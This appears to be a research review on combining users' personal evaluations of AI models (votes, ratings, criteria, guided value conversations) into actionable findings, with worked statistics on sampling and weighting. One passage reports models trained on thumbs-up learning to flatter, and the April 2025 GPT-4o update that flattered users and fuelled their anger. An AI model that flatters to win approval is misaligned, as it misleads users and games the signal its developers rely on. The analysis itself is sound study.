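# Combining many personal evaluations of AI models into findings developers can act on

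## What personal evaluations are and why combining them is hard

A personal evaluation is one person's judgement of an AI model by that person's own standards. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write a response to whatever a user types (the prompt). Developers also test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Benchmarks work well for arithmetic, or for code that either runs or fails. They are a poor guide to tone, to whether a response fits somebody's job, and to how a model should handle a question on which people disagree, so a person has to read the response and judge it.

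Many users already evaluate models themselves. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media and found that 82% had tried out models with their own prompts or tasks. They also found that 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Nearly all the volunteers were technical people who use AI every day, so the figures describe enthusiasts. The difficulty for developers is learning from many such judgements at once.

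### The forms a judgement takes

The simplest personal evaluation is a button press. When a user asks for a packing list, likes it and presses the thumbs-up, the developer stores the conversation with a score of 1. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that learns from a similar signal, a heart emoji. Its designers chose the heart because it is hard to misread and because it correlated with broader signs of satisfaction, such as users coming back.

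In a blind vote, a user compares two responses without knowing which model wrote which. For example, someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat and gets one response that argues for an answer and another that lays out the main positions. Choosing the better response is a pairwise comparison, and the public leaderboard Arena ranks models using votes like this.

A criterion is a written statement of what a good response should do or avoid. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project at OpenAI, asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rate criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and to add their own. One prompt was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. One criterion for it called for arguments on both sides, so that users could reach their own conclusion, and another called for a clear, one-sided stance, so no single response can meet both.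 The scores also need careful interpretation, because a criterion added by a participant was rated only by that participant, and its score can reflect one person's wish.

The most laborious form is a home-made test, which consists of some prompts and a rule for what counts as a pass. The programmer Simon Willison built one for haiku. It has two prompts, checks that each response has exactly three non-empty lines, and gives a pass rate for each model. The rule can also be written in plain sentences. A sample test on Weval, an open platform for tests that users write, has someone ask for help with their taxes. A good response asks at least one clarifying question before it suggests anything, and is between 30 and 500 words long. Software counts the words, and a language-model judge (a language model that decides whether a response meets a criterion) checks for the question. The media company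 Every (2026) is building a personal benchmark for each of its employees from the corrections they already give AI in their daily work.

### What a developer needs

Suppose a developer has gathered a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, a million votes, and a few thousand criteria and tests. To change the model, the developer needs to know which behaviour people object to, who objects, how much they mind, and how to check that a fix worked. Almost no single item provides all of this information.

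A thumbs-down applies to a whole response, so it doesn't show whether the user disliked a factual error, a bad joke or the length. Votes for one response over another have the same problem. Hitzig and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 on a request from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. They point out that if they had known only which version people preferred, they could have attributed the preference to length, nuance, specificity or confidence. The participants' criteria narrowed down the explanation. The lower-scoring version had not encouraged the parent to express unconditional love, and it had missed a criterion that asked for conversation starters and a short script.

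Comments on an error also help models fix it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good responses and had models revise them. A small model fixed 43% of the errors on its own and 78% with a simulated user's comment. A larger model fixed 86% on its own and 96% with a comment.

In real conversations, though, many comments apply only to the person who made them. For example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. The complaint is fair, but it isn't a reason to give everyone vegan recipes. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort real comments, it classified only 47.9% as applying to all future users with the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of its classifications in a sample of 165. About half of this feedback would therefore have misled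 a developer who treated it as general instructions.

Some people know exactly what is wrong with a model but have nowhere to report it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* describes a hypothetical doctor in Mumbai whose chatbot attributes a well-nourished patient's joint pain, fatigue and hair loss to malnutrition and poor sanitation, and overlooks autoimmune disease. She could identify the behaviour and the patients it hurts, and write a test for it. The Project, which runs Weval, wants to pool hundreds of such tests because a company can dismiss a single one as an edge case.

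That seems right for errors of fact but is less clear for matters of fit, where different people can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote coding problems for particular kinds of user and had language models judge the responses from that user's point of view. In a match between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the win rate for a beginner went from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the rewritten ones, while for an advanced user it went from 91% to 58%. The users were simulated, so the size of the swing is uncertain, but a pooled score that leaves out who wrote each test would hide such a difference.

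An actionable finding specifies the behaviour to change, the people who want it changed and a test of whether it has changed. Ideally it also includes some measure of how much they care. For example, "Nurses who ask about doses want the figure before the warnings, and on 50 new dosing questions the figure should come first at least 45 times" is actionable, while "Users dislike the new model" is not.

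### Noise, or people who want different things

When two people judge the same response differently, the cause may be a mistake or a real disagreement. If 90 of 100 people say a response contains an arithmetic error and ten say it doesn't, the ten probably read too fast. Here there is a right answer, and as long as most people get it right and the mistakes are independent, collecting more judgements reduces the mistakes' effect on the result. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts that dataset builders have traditionally worked this way, assuming one correct label per item and aggregating judgements to remove disagreement.

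Under the other interpretation, everyone understood the response correctly but wants different things from it. Averaging then has no errors to cancel, and the result either favors one preference over the others or falls at a midpoint that nobody wanted.

Both situations occur, often in the same survey. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asking them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much various qualities matter in a model. Answers were close together for factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89 with standard deviations of 14 to 16. People disagreed more about how much it matters that a model fits their values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

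Even experts who train together can apply different standards to the same response. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health messages on five-point scales, after a 90-minute joint practice session. One scale covered how clearly a response marked the limits of what an AI can do. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4 on this scale, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of those a 2, which is too consistent a difference to be random error. In interviews, C explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Averaging their marks gives a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's standard. Three raters cannot show how common such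 disagreements are, but they do show that disagreements can persist despite shared training and a shared scoring guide.

Telling noise from real differences between raters takes more data than many collections have. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how people label hateful and offensive posts, had three raters per post and acknowledges that a 2–1 split might only mean that one rater misread the post. More raters help because chance errors average out, while real differences remain. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites an experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persisted as ratings accumulated. Information about raters' backgrounds also helps. *NUTMEG* (Ivey and Gauch, 2025) uses it to remove careless labels while keeping disagreement between groups.

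### One hundred users and a contested question

Suppose 100 users ask a model a contested moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. The model can give a direct view (D) or a neutral survey of the main views (N). Sixty users prefer D and 40 prefer N.

If one of the two responses were simply correct, this would be a good result. If each user judged independently and was right 60% of the time, a majority of 100 users would be right about 97% of the time, and asking more users could bring that arbitrarily close to 100%. The developer could treat the 40 as mistaken and ignore them.

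But the 40 want a model that withholds its opinions on such questions, and that preference is not a mistake. Asking 10,000 users would give roughly 6,000 and 4,000, which measures the same conflict more precisely. The developer could have the model give D to everyone, give N to everyone, give D six times out of ten, ask each user which they would like, or write a survey that ends with a view. The counts fit all of these policies equally well, so choosing among them takes some principle about what the majority may impose and what the minority is owed. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the people who supply the judgements really disagree, fitting a model to those judgements is no longer just estimation and becomes a way of aggregating preferences. Social choice theory, which grew up around voting, studies such procedures.

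### How the judgements reach the model

Training can use people's judgements directly, but people can't judge every response a model writes during training. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called a reward model, on judgements they have already collected. It predicts how well people would like a response and gives the prediction as a single number. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating can combine several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. However, a single number hides disagreement between people. On the meat question, D gets a higher score than N because more people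 chose it, and training pushes the model towards D for all 100 users. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation magnifies even small gaps in score, so a 60–40 split among people can result in a model that gives D nearly every time.

### Four ways to get it wrong

When the developer uses the 100 users' judgements to change the model, it may hear from the wrong people, the rule for combining judgements may distort what they said, voters may cheat, or the developer may optimise for the score instead of what it was meant to measure.

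A sample can be unrepresentative without anyone intending it. If a survey reaches all 40 users who prefer N but only 30 of the 60 who prefer D, N wins even though most users prefer D. Kirk and colleagues made an unusual effort to recruit people around the world, but their sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and included only English speakers.

The choice of rule matters even when everyone takes part and tells the truth. Suppose we score how much people care about getting their choice, and the 60 who want D care one point each while the 40 who want N care three points each. D wins 60 to 40 if we count people, but N wins 120 to 60 if we count points. Other rules discard information. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each comparison to its majority winner before training, which makes a 60–40 split look the same as a 99–1 split.

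Under a head count, 21 fake accounts would let N win, 61 to 60. A count of points gives real users an incentive to cheat more subtly, by exaggerating their preferences. If the 60 guess that points are being counted and all report three points when they feel one, D wins by 180 to 120.

The last danger is that developers may train a model to do well on personal evaluations without making it more useful. A model that opens every response by praising the user's question might collect thumbs-ups from all 100 and handle the question no better than before. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, found that users tend to press the thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups learns to flatter. Developers could also train for home-made tests that become famous. Willison (2026) asks every new model to draw a pelican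 riding a bicycle, and people now run studies to find out whether AI companies train their models for this test. In the most damaging known case, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its training. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because trials with a small group of users had gone well. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

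## Deciding what to ask users for

Pressing a thumbs-up takes a second, while a guided conversation about values can take 20 minutes. Developers can therefore collect far more of the quick judgements, but they can't later recover information they didn't ask for. The main options, from least to most effort for the user, are thumbs up or down, pairwise comparisons, rankings, numerical ratings, written reasons and guided conversations.

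### Thumbs, comparisons and rankings

A thumbs-up shows that a user found one response acceptable, but not whether they would have preferred another. If the 100 users in the eating-meat example rate both responses separately, the direct view (D) might get a thumbs-up from all 60 users who prefer it and 25 of the other 40. The neutral survey (N) might get one from all 40 who prefer it and 50 of the other 60. N would then lead 90 to 85, although most users prefer D. In a real product, many users also give no rating, and a developer can't tell whether they are content or just busy.

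A pairwise comparison makes the user choose, but they have to read two responses. The developer learns which one the user prefers but, as with thumbs ratings, not why. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a vote also doesn't show how strong the preference is. It doesn't show whether people voted for what suits them or for what they think is good for the public, and they can't ask for a response they weren't shown.

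Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, but the person has to read all four and keep them in mind. A ranking also shows which responses the same person likes, while separate votes from different people don't. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often split rankings into pairwise votes before training. If developers also discard the record of who ranked what, they lose the information about which preferences belong to the same person. Even a complete ranking doesn't show whether first and second place were nearly tied or far apart.

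### Why one comparison per person is too little

Suppose the 100 users compare a brief and a detailed answer to some other question and split 50–50. Perhaps hardly anyone cares and people click more or less at random, in which case the developer can pick either version. But perhaps 50 users always want brief answers and 50 always want detailed ones, and then any single choice will annoy half the users.

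Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes fit both cases equally well. The votes also fit a third case, in which people would have answered "no preference" if the form had let them. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the cases, because all three produce the same 50–50 split however many people vote.

Asking the same people again helps distinguish random clicking from fixed disagreement. About half will change their answer if they click at random, and nobody will if they belong to fixed camps. To measure this, Saravanan and colleagues start with the rate at which two different people disagree, subtract the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, and double the result. The measure is 0 when everyone has the same leaning and 1 when there are two equal camps whose members never change their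 answers.

On the meat question, two users picked at random disagree about 48% of the time. If 48 of the 100 users changed their answer when asked again, the measure would be 0, and the 60–40 vote would reflect a shared slight leaning towards D. If only 10 changed, the measure would be 2 × (0.48 − 0.10) = 0.76, out of a maximum of 0.96 for a 60–40 vote, so most of the disagreement would be stable. A hundred repeated answers are plenty to tell these two situations apart.

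The calculation assumes that people's second answers aren't influenced by their first. Someone who remembers their first vote may repeat it to be consistent, which would make the camps look more stable than they are. It therefore makes sense to wait a while before asking again and to swap the order of the responses. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, where memory isn't a problem.

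A "no preference" button shows how many people have no preference, but not whether the others hold stable views. To separate all three explanations, a developer needs both the button and some repeated questions. Only a small subset of users needs to get the repeated questions.

### Why vote shares can't fix average benefit

A developer may want the response that gives users the greatest average benefit, which economists call average welfare. In the earlier example, the 60 users who preferred D cared one point each and the 40 who preferred N cared three, so giving everyone D instead of N would lower the total benefit by 60 points. If the 60 cared three points each and the 40 only one, the same choice would raise the total by 140 points, but the vote would still be 60–40.

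Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem remains when voting is partly random and people are more likely to pick a response the more they prefer it. In the standard model of such votes, someone who prefers a response by 4 points picks it 98% of the time, and by 8 points almost always, so doubling the strength of their preference adds hardly any votes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also concludes that when people differ, nobody can learn the average benefit from anonymous preferences.

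Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, seem to prove the opposite, namely that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average benefit. Their result depends on three conditions:

- A user's benefit from a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, such as its length or neutrality. In practice the features would be the numbers with which a language model represents a text.
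- Every user's weights have the same overall size, so nobody cares more than anyone else in total.
- The developer can produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen mix of features.

Under these conditions, the developer can learn how much users care about each quality of a response from what they will give up for it. For example, a user who chooses a clumsy neutral response over a polished direct one cares more about neutrality than style. By asking many users to choose between randomly varied pairs of responses, the developer can estimate the average weight users give each quality and use those weights to calculate the average benefit of any response.

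This is consistent with the 60–40 example, where the developer had votes on only one pair and people could care by any amount. The result depends heavily on the second condition. If some people care three times as much about everything, they vote as they would if they cared less, so no number of comparisons will reveal the difference. Treating everyone's total as equal is a reasonable way to give each person the same say, but it is a decision about fairness, and developers can't confirm it from the votes.

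### What two comparisons or a best-of-three choice add

Asking each person for only one comparison can hide opposing groups of users, even when it gives the right average. Ge and colleagues describe a population in which half the users have one set of weights on the features of a response and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Every pair of responses then splits users 50–50, whether they disagree about neutrality or about length. A developer who wants to avoid responses that half the users hate can't tell from these comparisons which feature divides them.

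With two comparisons per person, the developer can tell whether neutrality or length divides the users by checking whether each person's choices consistently follow neutrality regardless of length, or the reverse. Ge and colleagues prove that, under the same three conditions, two comparisons each are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, including the size of each camp and how far apart the camps are. Estimating the finer details takes more users, but not more comparisons per user.

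A single graded comparison per person can serve the same purpose. Users say whether they strongly prefer one response, and the developer counts only the strong preferences. This requires more control over the responses, because the developer has to set how much they differ as well as in what way. It also assumes that everyone means the same strength of preference by "strongly", which is doubtful in practice.

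Another option is to show users three responses and ask for the best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies what such choices reveal about which responses appeal to the same people. Suppose 100 users compare two direct responses and one neutral one, and every pair splits 50–50. These pairwise votes don't show whether the same users tend to like both direct responses, but a three-way choice does. If they do, the two direct responses will split their supporters, and close to 50 users will pick the neutral one. If liking one direct response has nothing to do with liking the other, each of the three will get about 33 votes.

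Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that asking users to pick the best of three responses is enough to identify each response's average benefit and the correlations between those benefits, provided that the benefits follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions). They also have to fix the zero point and the scale, so the results show only relative benefit. A population that cares deeply could make the same choices as one that hardly cares at all. The bell curve also poorly describes two opposed camps with nobody in between, which may be the case that worries a developer most.

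Developers may be able to learn something about how strongly users prefer a response from how long they take to choose, without asking them anything extra. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that choice times can carry this information. These times need careful interpretation, because people also take longer when the responses are long or when they are interrupted, and careless users choose quickly.

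### Ratings and reasons

Developers can ask users to rate how good a response is on a numerical scale. In the PRISM survey described earlier, participants typed a prompt, received up to four responses from different models and rated each from 1 to 100. The best and worst responses in a conversation were typically 52 points apart, so people did use the scale to express large differences. But two people who think equally well of a response may rate it 80 and 60, and users who know their ratings count can exaggerate them.

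A rating also combines everything the user noticed, including things nobody asked about. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 PRISM responses rated by 1,396 people. Among responses to the same prompt, those that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after controlling for other features and the model that wrote them. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.9 points higher, and refusals or reminders that the model is an AI with scores 2.1 points lower. Warnings and caveats made almost no difference. These are associations, so longer responses may have scored higher partly because they contained more useful content.

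Asking people why they chose a response gives developers limited help in deciding what to change. PRISM participants rated how much each of seven qualities, such as being factual or creative, mattered to their choice. Chen and colleagues found that these ratings closely matched how well participants thought the response had done on the same quality, but were only weakly related to the response's measurable features. Participants also saw longer responses as more factual. Someone who says they chose a response because it was informative may be reporting their impression accurately, without realising that length helped create it. A developer who takes that reason literally might add facts and see no improvement in ratings.

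The general priorities that participants stated at the start of the survey have a similar weakness. Participants who put more weight on a quality gave higher ratings to models that other people considered strong on it, but their priorities didn't predict how they responded to text features chosen to represent the qualities. This is partly due to the features, since counting names and numbers is a crude way to measure whether a text is factual.

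Specific complaints were more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less credit for length, and people who had asked for longer ones gave more. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities added no detectable information about how much credit they gave. The software that searched participants' comments found clear requests for shorter answers from only 7% of them and for longer answers from 24%, but it missed roughly four in five such requests. To find out how long responses should be, it's better for developers to ask users about length than whether they value concise, helpful AI.

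Even so, developers can learn little about an individual from a handful of conversations. A model trained on everyone's ratings predicted which of two responses a person would prefer with 65.8% accuracy. Adding that person's specific comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model with no personal information raised it by 1.11. The median participant had only six conversations, so longer histories might improve predictions more.

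### What people mean when they answer in their own words

Open questions let people raise things the developer hadn't thought of. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied 1,500 answers to a PRISM question that asked people to write two to five sentences telling an AI how to behave. One researcher read all of them and sorted what people wanted into a list of values, and a second researcher independently sorted a tenth of the answers.

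Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But the people who explained what they meant by it wanted different things. Some wanted all sides of an issue so they could make up their own minds, some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted the model to say unpopular or politically incorrect things. A developer who counted requests for "truthfulness" would see broad agreement but still not know what the model should say about a disputed question.

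People disagreed on other matters, including human-like behaviour. Of the 229 who mentioned it, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and the rest were undecided or unclear. Many people also attached conditions to their wishes. One wrote that the AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". People can't express a default with an exception by voting between a warm response and a cool one. A developer who knew about such conditions could satisfy many people on both sides.

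People don't always vote for what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. They found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show how training on votes could make a model less truthful even if its users want the truth.

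Open answers take more work to interpret. The two researchers' agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. People also write whatever comes to mind first, so someone who doesn't mention safety may take it for granted.

Detailed rating forms avoid some of this but cost more. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 1,079 people marked which of 19 values they saw in social media posts. Each person spent about an hour rating 30 posts and earned $15, or 50 cents per post, so the ratings cost about $16,000 in total. The raters still agreed little about which values a post expressed.

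### A guided conversation about values

The most demanding option is to help people work out what they care about before they answer. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, tried this in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI and described the first results in *OpenAI x DFT*. The institute recruited 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

Each participant read a difficult message addressed to ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. A chatbot then asked how ChatGPT should respond and why. It asked for personal stories and role models, and tried to find the reasons behind slogans. For instance, a participant who first said that the girl should talk to a religious leader might have said so because they wanted her to have wise people in her life to advise her. The chatbot turned the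 participant's answers into a short card describing what ChatGPT should pay attention to, which the participant could edit.

Participants then read three stories, written by a language model, about people who had moved from one value to another. In one, a parent who used to focus on discipline now focuses on the child's curiosity. Participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. When most agreed and few thought the reverse, the Institute drew an arrow from the first value to the second. Developers can use the resulting network, called a moral graph, to see which considerations people think should take priority in a given situation.

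Participants largely agreed on the direction of the arrows, and the Institute dropped only two of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes because of disagreement. Some 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% said they had gained substantial respect for people on the other side of politics. Participants thought a list of viewpoints was less wise than helping people find a mentor or think critically about the viewpoints. If the 100 users felt the same way about the meat question, the best response might be neither D nor N.

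The obvious objection is that people may agree on values but disagree about how to apply them. People on both sides of the abortion debate can accept that the girl needs wise advice and still object to the advisers ChatGPT suggests. The participants never used a model trained on the graph, and the Institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has real consequences that some people dislike. The stories may also have encouraged agreement, because they presented the second value as something the person had come to realise.

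The different meanings of "truthfulness" in PRISM support the objection. It may apply less to the Institute's cards, which are more specific than a single word and each belong to a particular situation. To find out, someone would have to write responses based on the cards and ask the same people whether those are the responses they had in mind. The Institute said it planned to do this. OpenAI's CoVal project starts closer to actual responses by asking people for criteria for a specific prompt.

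### Matching the question to the decision

The right question depends on what the developer will do with the answer.

| Decision | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Has an update made responses worse? | Thumbs, with space for a comment |
| Which of two versions should everyone get? | Pairwise comparisons with a "no preference" button |
| Should users get a setting? | The same comparison twice, or several comparisons or best-of-three choices per person |
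| Does a minority care more than the majority? | Comparisons with "slightly better" and "much better", or ratings |
| What exactly should change? | Comments on specific responses, and direct questions about visible features such as length |
| How should the model handle a contested topic? | Open answers or guided conversations, followed by votes on responses based on them |

For the meat question, the developer could ask all 100 users to compare D and N, with options including "much better", "slightly better" and "no preference", and then ask them again two weeks later. This would take each person a few minutes. If nearly half switch between D and N, D is a sensible default and few people will mind. If almost everyone makes the same choice again and calls it much better, a setting is probably worth building. The developer could also interview ten people who chose D and ten who chose N about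 what was wrong with the response they rejected, and use their answers to write a third response.

All of this requires the developer to know which answers came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that training datasets typically omit identifiers for the people who supplied the judgements. Storing an anonymous user code with each answer would fix that without taking more of users' time.

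## Deciding whose evaluations count, and how much

A developer that stores an anonymous code for each user can count people as well as votes, and the two counts can give opposite results. Suppose the 100 users can vote on the meat question as often as they like. Each of the 40 who prefer the neutral survey (N) submits five votes, and each of the 60 who prefer the direct view (D) submits one. N gets 200 of the 260 votes, or 77%, although only 40% of users prefer it. The N supporters' votes are all honest, but they may have voted more often because they care more about the question or because they have more time.

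### Volunteers and heavy contributors

Most users never volunteer an opinion, and those who do tend to have a strong interest in AI or a complaint about a recent change. Kirk and colleagues compared how models ranked with the paid participants recruited for their PRISM survey and with the volunteers who vote on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called Arena, using the same ranking method for both. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse among the PRISM participants, and some small open models, such as Zephyr-7B, did significantly better. Part of the gap arises because PRISM participants were instructed to discuss values and controversies, while Arena's volunteers brought more coding and other tasks.

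The simplest way to stop heavy contributors from dominating is to cap the number of votes per person. With a cap of one, N's share falls back to 40%. With a cap of two, N still gets 80 of 140 votes, or 57%, so a loose cap can still produce the wrong winner.

Another option is to keep every vote but give each person the same total weight. Each vote from someone who votes five times then counts as a fifth of a vote, and N again gets 40%. This is better than a cap when the five votes are about different prompts, since the developer doesn't have to throw any away. It also handles people who change their minds, since a user who votes three times for N and twice for D adds 0.6 to N and 0.4 to D.

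Heavy contributors may know the model better and have more to lose, for example because they use it at work all day. That is a good reason to read their comments closely when looking for faults, but a weaker reason to let them outvote everyone else on what the default should be. Extra votes from the same person add less certainty than they seem to, so if 100 people cast 260 votes, the developer should calculate the margin of error from the 100 people. All of this assumes one account per person, which fake accounts can undermine.

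### Recruiting people who wouldn't have volunteered

Equal weights still leave out users who don't respond. To reach them, the developer can pick user codes at random and invite those users to answer. Every user then has the same chance of being invited, whatever they think of the model.

However, people can still ignore the invitation. Suppose the developer invites 1,000 users, of whom 600 prefer D and 400 prefer N. If 5% of the D supporters and 10% of the N supporters reply, N wins 40 to 30. If the developer offers payment and sends reminders, and the response rates rise to 60% and 70%, D wins 360 to 280. That is 56% of the replies, close to the true 60%. The gap between the two response rates is now larger in percentage points, but it matters much less because most people have answered. A random sample with a low response rate is therefore not much better than an open vote, and developers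 should always publish the rate.

Developers can also hire a panel from a survey company or an online work platform. Panels are quick, but they include only people who sign up for paid online tasks. Kirk and colleagues recruited through one such platform, Prolific, where most workers outside the UK and the US are in Europe and North America. To keep those countries from dominating, they ran 33 separate national studies and set quotas so that each region of the world had a similar number of participants. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes a larger effort of this kind, in which the Project held six online discussions that year with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. It used stratified sampling, which means dividing a population into groups and recruiting from each.

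A panel that matches the general public isn't a sample of a product's users. In PRISM, for instance, 16% of participants had never knowingly used a language model before the study.

### Reweighting to known shares

A developer can correct for a sample with the wrong mix of people if each group's true share of the population is known. Suppose 100 people say whether they approve of a new behaviour. Eighty belong to group A, where 70% approve, and 20 belong to group B, where 30% approve. That makes 56 + 6 = 62 approvals, or 62%. But the two groups are equally large in the population, so weighting them equally lowers the estimate to 50%.

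Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. This is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for B. The weighted approval is half of 70% plus half of 30%, or 50%, compared with 62% before weighting.

The correction makes the result less certain. Each person in B now counts as much as four people in A, so if two people in B had answered differently, the result would have moved by five points. Survey researchers express this loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 156.25, so the effective sample size is 10,000 / 156.25 = 64. The 100 weighted answers are about as informative as 64 equally weighted answers, and the margin of error grows from about 10 points to about 12.

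The loss is much worse when a group is nearly absent. With 95 people from A and five from B, the effective sample would be only 19. Recruiting more people from B is then better than relying on large weights. If that isn't possible, the developer can limit the weights and accept some bias in return for less noise. In the 80–20 sample, counting B as 35% of the population instead of 50% gives an approval of 56% and an effective sample of 88.

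Reweighting also corrects only for characteristics that the developer has measured. In the low-response survey that N won by 40 to 30, if the people who favour D and those who favour N are similar in age, sex and country, weighting by those characteristics leaves N at 57%. The people who replied differ from those who didn't in how much they care about the question, which isn't recorded in any census.

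### How the choice of raters changes the winner

The PRISM dataset, from late 2023, is still useful because it records who gave each rating, even though better models have since replaced the 21 in it. Its participants held 8,011 conversations, and the UK and US samples roughly matched the census by age, sex and ethnicity.

The rankings varied by participants' region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly. To keep talkative participants and unusual topics from distorting the rankings, they used only the 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of conversations of each type.

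Another experiment simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. The researchers drew groups at random, selected the model that each group's members had rated highest on average, and measured how much the wider population liked it. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the US sample, 100 men made worse choices for the population than 100 people drawn from everyone. A group of 100 white participants seemed to do better for the population on average than a mixed group, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white group, but its choices left non-white participants worse off.

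No model would have pleased everyone in any of the groups. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared next to three others picked at random, people chose it only 45% of the time.

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so different groups were partly rating different things. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by having 1,095 participants in the US and Germany each rate five items from the same set of responses to gender-related prompts. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

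Ali and colleagues then trained models on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. These effects are modest, and a language model did the scoring. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement about toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so a developer can't learn what a group wants by asking only a few of its members.

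More recent datasets include enough people to study such differences in detail. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a public dataset from Meta called Community Alignment.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
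| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with balanced samples | UK, US | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Prompts that at least ten people judged | None | 2,582 |

The last row matters most for combining judgements, because if only one person judges each prompt, nobody can tell whether others would have disagreed. Even here, only 2,215 of the 3,603 people belong to the balanced samples, which are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but not by education or region.

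Zhang and colleagues also found that recruiting the right people isn't enough if none of the responses suits them. They had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. For everyday requests such as travel tips and writing help, participants chose between responses that leaned towards different values, for example secular or traditional ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their responses matched the values of only 41% of people.

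This affects any vote between ordinary model responses. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one leaned toward traditional values only 15% of the time on average. A religious user who votes on the other 85% of sets has to pick the least bad option, and the developer records a preference for a secular response. Developers can easily reduce this problem by changing the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

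### Which population should count

Reweighting requires a target population, and no statistic can determine which one is right. In the example with groups A and B, suppose 80% of current users belong to A, the two groups are equally large in the country as a whole, and the new behaviour mainly affects B. Approval is then 62% among current users, 50% among the public and 30% among the people most affected. All three figures are correct, but a developer who requires majority approval would launch the behaviour based on the first and drop it based on the third.

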